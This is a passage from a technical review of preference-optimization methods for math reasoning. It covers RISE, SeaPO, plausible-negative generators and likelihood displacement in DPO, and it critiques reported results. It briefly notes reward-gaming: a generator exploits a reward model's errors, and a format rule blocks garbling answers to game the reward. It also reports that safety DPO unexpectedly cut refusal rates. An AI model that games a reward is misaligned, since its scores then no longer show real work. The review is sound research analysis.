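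Since each bad answer in SeaPO is an edit of a good one, the data would also suit DPO. Rao and colleagues tried both DPO and KTO with Qwen2.5-7B, and the new bad answers mattered far more than the choice of loss. Training on the original UltraFeedback answers raised the model's average score from 64.3 to 64.8 with DPO and to 65.7 with KTO. Training on the edited answers raised it to 69.4 with DPO and to 70.2 with KTO.

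The effect on mathematics varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.2% to 56.5% on MATH and from 72.5% to 75.4% on GSM8K, and the 14-billion-parameter version also improved on both. But Llama3-8B fell from 28.0% to 25.8% on MATH, from 75.1% to 72.2% on GSM8K, and from 68.5% to 62.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its average across seven scores still rose by 3.6 points, because its two scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 18.8 and 14.3 points. The other five scores fell by 1.5 points on average.

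The large gain for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH is also somewhat suspect. Xu and colleagues measured 74.4% for the same model before any extra training, 27 points above the starting score Rao and colleagues report. With a baseline that low, the prompt or the grading may have kept correct solutions from being counted, and part of the gain may come from answers that are easier for the grader to parse.

The SeaPO experiments also fill two gaps left by RISE, one of which is whether a model has to edit its own work. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on errors inserted by models of three sizes. On MATH, it scored 56.5% when trained on its own edits, 55.6% with edits by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 55.0% with edits by a 72-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the largest editor was ahead by 8.1 points. Self-editing is convenient, but these results suggest it is not essential.

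The other gap is how often a prompted edit succeeds. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, found logic errors in 11,249 answers before editing and in 45,815 after it. If it judged one edit for each of the 64,000 prompts, more than a quarter of the edits either lacked the requested error or contained one that the judge missed. RISE's failure rate may be lower, because it is easier to insert errors into arithmetic than into essays and explanations.

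As in RISE, choosing the type of error did not help on MATH. Edits with no type specified led to 56.6%, slightly above the standard mixture and each type used alone. On GSM8K, training on correctness errors, which include miscalculations, gave a score of 69.6%, below the untrained model's, whereas training on hallucinations raised it to 74.4%. A mixture of logic and correctness errors reached 79.8%. It is hard to find a principle in these figures, and there may not be one, since each setting was run only once.

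### Wrong solutions that score above right ones

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that ordinary failed attempts are often too easy to tell from correct solutions. They instead use Plausible Negative Samples (PNS), solutions that read well but end in a wrong answer, and train a generator by reinforcement learning to write them.

They begin by training a reward model with 4 billion parameters to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B. For each problem it writes eight solutions, and training makes those that earn more than the group's average more probable. With the weights that Di and colleagues use, the reward for a solution $y$ is

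$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{rm}}(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if the format is right and the answer is wrong} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if the format and the answer are both right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the same scale, $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a language model's score for whether the reasoning is relevant, supports its conclusion, follows the instructions and avoids repetition. A wrong answer in the right format therefore receives a reward between 1 and 2, and a right answer receives at most 0.5. Without the format rule, a model could easily get a high reward by garbling the final answer so that the program counts it as wrong. The rule also requires the solution to show real calculations.

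In one example, the reward model scores a correct solution at 3.21, an ordinary failed attempt at −3.13 and a plausible wrong solution at 3.34. Di and colleagues clip such scores to the range from −3.5 to 3.5, round them to the nearest of eleven values and then rescale them. The score of 3.34 becomes 3.5, so $r_{\text{rm}}$ is 1, while −3.13 becomes −3, so $r_{\text{rm}}$ is 0.07. If the two wrong solutions have the same $r_{\text{cot}}$, the reward for the plausible one is 0.46 higher.

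A solution that scores well with this reward model may not convince a mathematician. Given one right and one wrong solution to problems from MATH, the reward model picked the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1. It still makes many mistakes, and the generator gets more reward by writing solutions that exploit them. However, the generator's errors do seem to differ in content from those in ordinary failed attempts. When another language model classified the errors, the generator's were mostly wrong facts, theorems or definitions inside an orderly argument, while ordinary failed attempts mostly contained faulty logic.

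The generator then supplies the rejected answers for DPO, and the model in training supplies the chosen ones from its own correct attempts. Di and colleagues apply this to three models already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for right answers. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, and the introduction attributes that figure to Qwen2.5-7B. Their results do not support it. Qwen2.5-7B averages 39.43 over seven tests after reinforcement learning and 39.89 after further training with PNS, a gain of 0.46. The 2.03 may come from subtracting 37.86 instead, the score of a model that had reinforcement learning and then SFT on wrong solutions, since that gives exactly 2.03.

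Di and colleagues miscalculate the averages by adding up seven scores and dividing by eight. The correct averages for Qwen2.5-7B are 45.06 and 45.59, a gain of 0.52 points. The gain is 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.28 for Llama3.1-8B. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B depends on a single test, ARC, a set of school science questions on which its score rose by 4.8 points. The model also improved on MATH and on two sets of problems from AIME, an American competition, but scored lower on the other three tests. Without ARC, its average would be 0.2 points lower than after reinforcement learning alone.

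Two other comparisons give better evidence for PNS. When Di and colleagues used ordinary failed attempts as the rejected answers, all three models did worse than with reinforcement learning alone, by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points. They also trained the original Qwen2.5-7B, without reinforcement learning first. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5, but fell to 32.3 when the generator's reward left out $r_{\text{rm}}$. Plausibility, as the reward model measures it, seems to help, though the differences are small and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

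The right and wrong solutions come from different models, so DPO may partly learn to avoid the generator's style. This matters most for Llama3.1-8B, whose rejected answers all come from a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B.

### Procedure, cost and kind of error

RISE requires the least of the methods below. Getting natural errors, or errors that run through a whole argument, takes more sampling, a stronger model or another round of training.

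| Method | Source of the wrong text | Main extra cost | Kind of error | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | The model edits one correct step | A short edit for each step | Slips of a few characters | Rejected |
| Step-DPO | Failed attempts, with a stronger model to find the step | The stronger model's judgments | Natural errors | Rejected |
| Step-Controlled DPO | An incorrect ending after a chosen step | More sampling | Errors somewhere after that step | Rejected |
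| MDPO | Failed attempts, with sampling or GPT-4 to find the step | Many continuations, and GPT-4 | Natural errors in reasoning and calculation | Rejected |
| EULER | A copy of the model trained to prefer wrong solutions | A DPO run, and the error model at test time | Mostly errors of reasoning | Shown as context |
| SeaPO | The model rewrites a whole good answer | One full rewrite for each answer | Wrong facts, bad logic, inventions | Rejected, without pairing |
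| PNS | A generator trained by reinforcement learning | A reward model, a judge and a reinforcement learning run | Mostly wrong facts and theorems | Rejected |

### How wrong a rejected solution should be

Xu and colleagues keep RISE's edits small so that training concentrates on the mistake. Rao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that rejected answers need errors a model can recognize. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to add errors to answers at four levels of severity: minor (few errors), moderate, major (many errors) and critical (almost entirely wrong). They then trained it on each set in turn.

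| Test | Untrained | Minor | Moderate | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 62.1 |
| TruthfulQA, single answer | 42.4 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 55.6 | 45.7 |
| Average of all seven scores | 64.3 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 64.4 |

Major errors have the best average score, mainly because of GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Minor errors score highest on MATH, but by a margin that could be chance. Every level of error lowered the GSM8K score, and major errors lowered it least. The seven scores for major errors are identical to those for edits with no type specified, so the two sets of results probably come from a single training run.

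Rao and colleagues class RISE's errors as major, which is odd because they define major as many errors in an answer, while RISE changes a few characters in one step. By their definition, RISE's errors are minor, the level that gave the best result on MATH. This fits RISE's own results, where raising the limit on edit size barely changed accuracy on MATH. So the amount of error made little difference on MATH, the one test where both groups varied it, until nearly the whole answer was wrong.

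The type of task may explain much of the remaining disagreement. One wrong number usually makes a mathematical solution wrong, so a small edit is enough to justify labelling the solution as rejected. An essay with one doubtful sentence may still be a good answer, and training the model to avoid it teaches very little. Answers to the general prompts in UltraFeedback therefore probably need more damaging edits before they should be labelled as rejected.

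How wrong the solutions should be may also depend on the loss. Step-level DPO contrasts only the altered step, whereas KTO lowers the probability of the whole bad answer, including the text that the edit left correct. KTO also raises the probability of that text in the good version, but it weights each answer separately, so the two effects need not cancel. Small errors could therefore work better with DPO. Rao and colleagues compared the two losses only on their mixed errors, so the severity results leave this open.

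The word "severe" also covers both how much of the text is wrong and how easy the error is to see. Changing 6 × 35 = 210 to 910 is a tiny edit but an implausible mistake, while a solution built on a false theorem may be wrong from the second line onwards and still look convincing. RISE limits how much of the text is wrong and PNS targets how easy the error is to see, so their results can both be right.

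Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, also found that plausibility matters, with models learning more from near misses, meaning plausible wrong answers. Their model, Likra, has a positive head fine-tuned on correct answers and a negative head fine-tuned on incorrect ones, and it scores an answer by the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Training the positive head made correct answers more likely but hardly reduced the likelihood of incorrect ones. Training the negative head made incorrect answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, although its training data included no correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret suggest that near misses help more because the model already gives correct answers a fairly high probability. This only weakly supports edits of a few characters, since a near miss can be wrong throughout. The setting is also very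 different from RISE's, because the negative head imitates the wrong answers and the final score only has to separate good answers from bad ones.

In the EULER experiments, Wu and colleagues dismiss basic calculation errors as too trivial to teach a model anything. This seems to contradict RISE, but the two methods use errors differently. EULER puts them in the prompt as warnings, while RISE trains the model to reject them. A warning about a tempting misreading of the problem can change how the model approaches it, but a warning about one random miscalculation is of little use because the model was unlikely to make that particular slip. Training the model to reject the slip can help more, if lowering its probability also makes similar slips less likely on other problems.

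Training data can include solutions that are wrong to different degrees. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the labels right and wrong with a score between 0 and 1 from a judge model. A sound solution with a minor arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. In the second of their two training stages, both solutions in a pair follow the same strategy. Their scores differ by at least 0.30 in 45% of the pairs and by less than 0.15 in 25%, so that the model learns from both obvious and subtle differences.

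A cleaner test of severity would edit the same correct solutions in four ways (small and plausible, small and implausible, large and plausible, large and implausible) and train one model on each set with the same loss. The probability that the untrained model assigns to the altered text could measure plausibility without relying on a reward model that the errors were designed to fool.

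## Training on pairs that differ by a few tokens

The edited steps in RISE are hard negatives, rejected answers that closely resemble the chosen ones. The resemblance focuses training on the mistake, but it also makes training fragile, because an update that makes the wrong step less likely can easily make the right one less likely too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drop in the chosen answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Both the focus and the fragility come from the way the DPO loss adds up over tokens.

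### What cancels and what remains

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum with one term per token. Let $w_k$ and $l_k$ be the $k$-th tokens of the chosen and the rejected step, and let $j$ be the first position where they differ. The gap between the two log ratios is then

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \sum_{k \ge j} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_k \mid x, w_{<k})} \;-\; \sum_{k \ge j} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l_k \mid x, l_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_k \mid x, l_{<k})},$$

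where $x$ is the problem with any earlier steps, and $w_{<k}$ and $l_{<k}$ are the tokens before position $k$.

In the café problem, the chosen version of step 1 is "The crates hold 6 × 35 = 210 oranges." and the rejected version has 220 instead. Everything up to and including the equals sign is the same in both versions, so those terms cancel. If each number is a single token, three tokens remain in each sum: the number, "oranges" and the full stop. In a full-solution pair, the sums usually cover nearly the whole text.

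The intended contrast is between the numbers, 210 and 220, but the word after them also affects the loss. "Oranges" is the same token in both versions, but it follows a different number in each, so its two terms do not cancel. Suppose its probability is 0.95 after 210 and 0.80 after 220. The two contexts are nearly identical, so many changes to the weights will shift the word's score by about the same amount in both. Raising the score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises its log-probability by $(1-p)\,\delta$. A shared increase would therefore add $0.05\,\delta$ on the chosen side and $0.20\,\delta$ on the rejected side, which narrows the gap. A shared decrease widens the gap and lowers the loss, so training makes "oranges" less likely even after the correct number.

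Training can also widen the gap by making "oranges" improbable only after 220. This lowers the loss but doesn't make the model less likely to write 220.

The text before the number cancels out of the loss, so the loss does not keep that text's probability from falling. If an update that separates 210 from 220 also makes "6 × 35" less likely, that drop does not change the loss.

### Two ways to the same loss

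Suppose that after "6 × 35 =" the untrained model gives 210 a probability of 0.70, gives 220 a probability of 0.10, and spreads the other 0.20 over all other tokens. Some training later, 210 has fallen to 0.60 and 220 to 0.01. Considering only this token, the log ratios are

$$h(y_w) = \log\frac{0.60}{0.70} = -0.154, \qquad h(y_l) = \log\frac{0.01}{0.10} = -2.303.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.4, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4 \times 2.148) = 0.353$, about half its starting value of 0.693. The odds of 210 against 220 have risen from 7:1 to 60:1. But sampling from these probabilities now gives something other than 210 in 40% of cases, up from 30%.

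| | 210 | 220 | All other tokens | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| After training, with displacement | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.353 |
| After a direct update of the scores | 0.897 | 0.015 | 0.088 | 0.353 |

The last row shows what would happen if training could adjust the model's output only at this position. A model gives every token a score, $z$, and makes the token's probability proportional to $e^{z}$. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore the difference between their scores. A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore raises the score of 210, lowers the score of 220 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Since the score of 210 rises relative to every other token's, its probability must rise. Raising one score and lowering the other by 1.07 produces the last row, which has exactly the same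 loss as the displaced case.

The fall from 0.70 to 0.60 must therefore come from weights that this token shares with other tokens and positions in the text, since a direct update of the scores cannot cause it.

### How shared weights lower the right token

To score possible next tokens, a language model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. The model also stores a list of the same length for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

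Training changes both the hidden embedding and the unembeddings. If the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the effect is the same as updating the scores directly, and the chosen token becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that it can never become less likely in this case. They use this result to argue against an explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who proposed that pushing down one token shifts its probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. This shift does happen, but the upward push on the chosen token outweighs it.

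The result is different when the hidden embedding can move. A gradient step moves it in the direction of the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one. In an invented example, the unembeddings have two entries each: (3, 1) for 210, (3, 0) for 220 and (0, 3) for a third token that holds the other 0.20 of the probability. Subtraction cancels the large first entry that 210 and 220 share, leaving the direction (0, 1). If the embedding moves 0.3 in that direction, the score of 210 rises by 0.3, the score of 220 stays the same and the score of the third token rises by 0.9. The probability of 210 then falls from 0.70 to 0.61, that of 220 falls from 0.10 to 0.07, and that of the third token rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The third token's probability rises because its unembedding, unlike the other two, points entirely along (0, 1). In real training, the unembeddings would change too and push 210 back up,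 so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues tested this with single-token answers. They fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers to statements it had to agree or disagree with, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

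In arithmetic, displacement would be benign if probability moved from "210" to another way of writing 210. Most alternatives are wrong numbers, and Razin and colleagues say that almost any displacement in mathematics is catastrophic because so few answers are correct.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, extend the argument to all the weights at once. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability, that is, the directions in which changing the weights would raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step,

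$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. The gap grows in any case, because the difference between the two changes is $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be the longer of the two, which is the condition under which both answers can fall together.

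They also show, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two answers share more tokens, though it can be small or negative at a single token. The café example fits this. If the only weights are the scores at the number and we treat all other tokens as one, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.14 and the inner product is −0.26, so the probability of 210 rises. The problem arises when many tokens affect the same weights.

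### Small edits or similar representations

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) saw the chosen answer lose probability during DPO in *Smaug*, and attributed this to the answers in each pair differing by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. Xu and colleagues cite this work as their reason for adding a similar term to RISE.

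Razin and colleagues think the number of edits is the wrong measure, and that what matters is whether the model represents the two answers similarly. They add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each answer, which gives $H_w$ for the chosen one and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

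They then sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance did not predict this drop. When the pairs were sorted that way, the chosen answers became more likely at almost every level of similarity.

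This result does not rule out that small edits cause displacement in RISE. UltraFeedback's most similar pairs are probably short or formulaic answers that happen to match, whereas in every RISE pair one answer is a copy of the other with a deliberate change. Razin and colleagues accept that small edits can cause displacement in the controlled settings that Pal and colleagues studied.

The CHES score is also harder to interpret for near-copies. Two identical answers have the same sums, so their score is exactly zero, and a RISE pair should score close to zero. In UltraFeedback, that is not necessarily a high score, because a rejected answer longer than the chosen one tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-corrected version, in which a score near zero probably ranks near the top. A near-zero score suggests that the upward and downward forces on the chosen step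 almost balance, and that small details of the pair determine whether the step's probability rises or falls. Xu and colleagues report neither this score nor the probabilities of the chosen steps, so their results don't show whether RISE's pairs raised or lowered those probabilities.

The two explanations lead to different precautions. If small edits cause the problem, a researcher should add a term to the loss to protect the chosen text. If similar representations cause it, it is better to remove the most similar pairs, which in RISE might mean removing most of the edited ones.

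### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

A striking case of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They had each model write two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and they preferred refusals. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one.

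Because the models already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models learned to prefer one refusal to the other, but training made both less likely and shifted the lost probability to answers that complied.

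Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though refusals increased less than with filtering.

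The parallel with RISE is only partial. Two refusals are both acceptable, so the model had little to learn from those pairs, whereas only one of 210 and 220 is correct. Razin and colleagues also do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO has worked well in many other settings. Still, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can move far against the aim of its training while the loss falls as intended.

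### Tests and remedies

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a single gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and an unrelated answer hardly changed. But an answer with a similar meaning also became more likely. The paper calls this effect semantic spillover and suggests that it may cause displacement. The chosen and rejected steps in a RISE pair are very similar, so raising the probability of one is likely to raise the other's, and lowering one is likely to lower the other.

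*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives where the lost probability goes. If the rejected answer becomes less likely and all but one of the remaining answers barely change, the chosen answer and that one other answer must together gain what the rejected one lost. The chosen answer gains most of it if it started out more likely than the other answer and the gradient similarities are favourable. In the displaced café example, the probability of 220 fell by 0.09 while that of the other tokens rose by 0.19, so the probability of 210 must have fallen by 0.10.

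Yuan and colleagues propose two changes to the training. The first scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them. With the squared lengths of 4 and 9 and the inner product of 5 from above, the chosen answer's probability would then rise slightly instead of falling, since 4/2 − 5/3 is positive. The second learns a mask that leaves most tokens out of the loss. RISE's pairs would allow a much simpler mask, because a program can find the altered tokens by comparing the two texts. Masking everything after the altered tokens would also remove the pressure on words such as "oranges". Xu and colleagues instead compute the loss over the whole step.

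A more radical option is to change the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) first proves that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. The optimal model for that version gives every answer in the data, including the preferred ones, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the data is at least as good. Mathematics usually meets this condition, because there is nearly always another way to word a correct solution.

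Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces each log ratio $h$ in the DPO loss with $h\,e^{-h}$, so larger drops in probability count disproportionately more. If the probability of 210 stayed at 0.70, DPO would have to lower that of 220 from 0.10 to about 0.012 to reach a loss of 0.353, while SquaredPO with the same $\beta$ would only have to lower it to about 0.041. The pressure on the wrong answer therefore fades sooner, which reduces the risk to the right answer.

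Pipano and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries, with GPT-4 judging how often the trained model's summaries beat the original model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. The chosen summaries still lost probability overall under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. SquaredPO prevented harm here, although a win rate of 51% means the model was hardly better than before any training. The experiment used one model, a $\beta$ of 0.01 and pairs that were not near-copies, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to RISE, where $\beta$ is 40 times larger. Pipano and colleagues also acknowledge that their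 proof shows their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

### RISE's loss

Xu and colleagues stay with ordinary DPO and add a safeguard. Their full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r < 0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad r = h(y_w).$$

The first two terms are the DPO losses on the step-level pairs and on the full-solution pairs. The third is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen text, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[r<0]$ equals 1 when the chosen text is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model and 0 otherwise, so the third term applies only after displacement has begun. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.4 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.5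 for the larger ones.

In the displaced café example, $r$ is −0.154, so the term applies. It adds 0.05 × −log 0.60, or 0.026, which raises the total loss from 0.353 to 0.379. That is still far below the starting value of 0.693, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.67 for the displaced state to score worse than no training. The term does give the direct update a lower total loss than the displaced state, since both have the same DPO loss and the term adds 0.026 only to the displaced state.

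The extra term affects the gradient more than the loss. In the displaced state, DPO pushes the log-probability of 210 up and that of 220 down, each with a strength of 0.119. The extra term adds 0.05 to the upward push, an increase of about 40%. As the DPO loss falls, DPO's push weakens while the extra term's push stays the same, and the two are equal when the DPO loss reaches about 0.13. The extra term therefore matters most late in training.

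The switch can miss a drop in the probability of a key token, because $r$ covers the whole chosen text. Suppose the probability of 210 falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while that of another word in the same step rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The first change contributes −0.154 to $r$ and the second contributes 0.172, so $r$ is positive and the term stays off even though 210 has become less likely. The term also trains the model to reproduce everything in the chosen text, including any false step that leads to a right answer.

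### What the ablation settles

Xu and colleagues trained both of their smaller models with and without the extra term.

| Model | Test | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 51.0 | 50.7 |

Results are better with the term in all four comparisons, but the largest difference on MATH, 0.5 points, is only 25 problems. If one in ten problems were solved by only one of the two versions of Qwen2-7B, the choice of test problems alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.45 points. Variation between training runs would add to that.

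The more serious limitation is that the ablation measures accuracy, although the term is meant to keep a probability from falling. Xu and colleagues generated every solution by greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. If the probability of 210 fell from 0.70 to 0.60, the greedy solution would not change, because 210 would still be the most likely token. Displacement could therefore have been widespread without the term and barely affected accuracy. The scores are also consistent with displacement having been rare, which is possible because RISE uses a high $\beta$, a low learning rate and only four passes through the data.

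Without the extra term, Qwen2-7B still improved from 52.2% to 59.4% on MATH, so training did not collapse. But that training included full-solution pairs, which may have kept the model stable. Training on the edited pairs alone raised the score to 58.1%, but that run presumably kept the extra term. No experiment used only edited pairs without the extra term, which is where displacement should be worst.

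### What to log during training

The DPO loss already requires the log-probabilities of both texts under both models, so collecting most of the evidence needed to detect displacement takes almost no extra work. Researchers should record the two log ratios separately, as well as the gap between them.

| Quantity | Healthy run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss and gap between log ratios | The loss falls and the gap grows | The same |
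| Chosen log ratio (mean, median and share below zero) | Stays near zero or rises | Falls with every pass through the data |
| Rejected log ratio | Falls | Falls steeply, with the chosen one following |
| Probabilities at the first differing token | The right token gains what the wrong one loses | All other tokens gain from both |
| Share of pairs with the log-likelihood term switched on | Small or shrinking | Growing |
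| Accuracy on held-out problems, with sampling | Rises | Stalls or falls |

Step-level and full-solution pairs need separate averages, because full solutions have many more tokens and would dominate a shared average. The log ratio for a full solution also needs to be divided by its number of tokens. If each token of a 200-token solution becomes 0.5% less likely, the log ratio for the whole solution is about −1, which makes a small change per token look large. For step-level pairs, the probabilities at the first differing token are more informative than any average over the step, because they would show a drop that the switch in RISE's loss misses.

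A failing run can look excellent on the first row of the table, because the loss falls smoothly and the model separates nearly all the pairs correctly even while the chosen log ratio falls. This happened in the DPO run of Pipano and colleagues. Its win rate was still above 50% after the first pass, when many chosen summaries had already begun to lose probability, but had dropped to 34.7% by the fourth.

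A falling chosen log ratio is a reason to check what the model now writes instead. A researcher can cut off the chosen step just before the altered token, sample many continuations, and grade them. If the model mostly writes the same number in another format, the displacement is benign. If it writes new wrong numbers, the researcher can retrain from an earlier checkpoint with a larger $\beta$ or $\lambda$, or with a mask. Such logs cover only the problems they come from, so they cannot replace tests of the finished model on other subjects.

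## Judging whether accuracy improved

Showing that a model has become better at mathematics requires testing it on new problems and comparing its score with the score it would have reached through simpler training. A training log that looks normal does not prove improvement. Xu and colleagues report higher scores on GSM8K and MATH for all six models they trained with RISE.

| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, RISE | MATH, untrained | MATH, RISE |
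|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 85.4 | 88.4 | 52.2 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 87.9 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.35 | 88.62 | 53.62 | 54.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.81 | 92.95 | 74.36 | 75.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9 | 95.1 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.1 | 94.0 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

Qwen2-7B gained by far the most on MATH, rising 7.7 points from 52.2 to 59.9, while the other models gained between 0.7 and 2.7 points. Xu and colleagues still report Qwen2-7B's gain as 7.9 points in the abstract of the version published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Rounding could shift the difference by only 0.1, so the 7.9 must involve some other score.

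The results on competition problems are weaker. RISE did not improve scores on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On Odyssey-MATH, a set of 387 competition-level problems, Qwen2-72B gained 3.7 points but Llama-3.1-70B did not improve. Xu and colleagues suggest that models fail AIME problems for reasons other than slips, and that training on fairly easy problems may have harmed a Llama model that Meta had already tuned on hard ones. Both explanations are plausible, but each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the test could not have shown a gain of one or two points.

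### How much the inserted errors add

RISE also trains on full-solution pairs, so measuring the effect of the inserted errors requires comparing it with DPO on those pairs alone. Xu and colleagues made this comparison in five settings, and the last column below shows the difference between the two methods on MATH.

| Setting | Untrained | DPO, full-solution pairs | RISE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
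| Qwen2-7B | 52.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, other training problems | 52.2 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 1.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.62 | 54.18 | 54.86 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.36 | 75.00 | 75.06 | 0.06 |

Ordinary DPO thus accounts for 6.0 points of Qwen2-7B's 7.7-point gain and nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's small gain. For Ministral-8B, the edited pairs added slightly more than DPO did. On GSM8K, the edited pairs also added 1.7 points for Ministral-8B, 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

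The "other training problems" are about 15,000 from the original training sets of GSM8K and MATH. RISE scored 1.4 points lower on the MATH test with them than with a collection made up largely of AQuA questions, even though they include problems from MATH's own training set. The choice of training problems therefore affected the score about as much as adding the edited pairs did.

The comparison favours RISE in one respect, because it had twice as many pairs as DPO for Qwen2-7B and up to four times as many for Llama-3.1-8B. If both methods made the same number of passes through their data, RISE also made more updates to the weights. Some of its lead could come from this extra training, and a second pair of ordinary attempts might have worked as well as the inserted mistakes.

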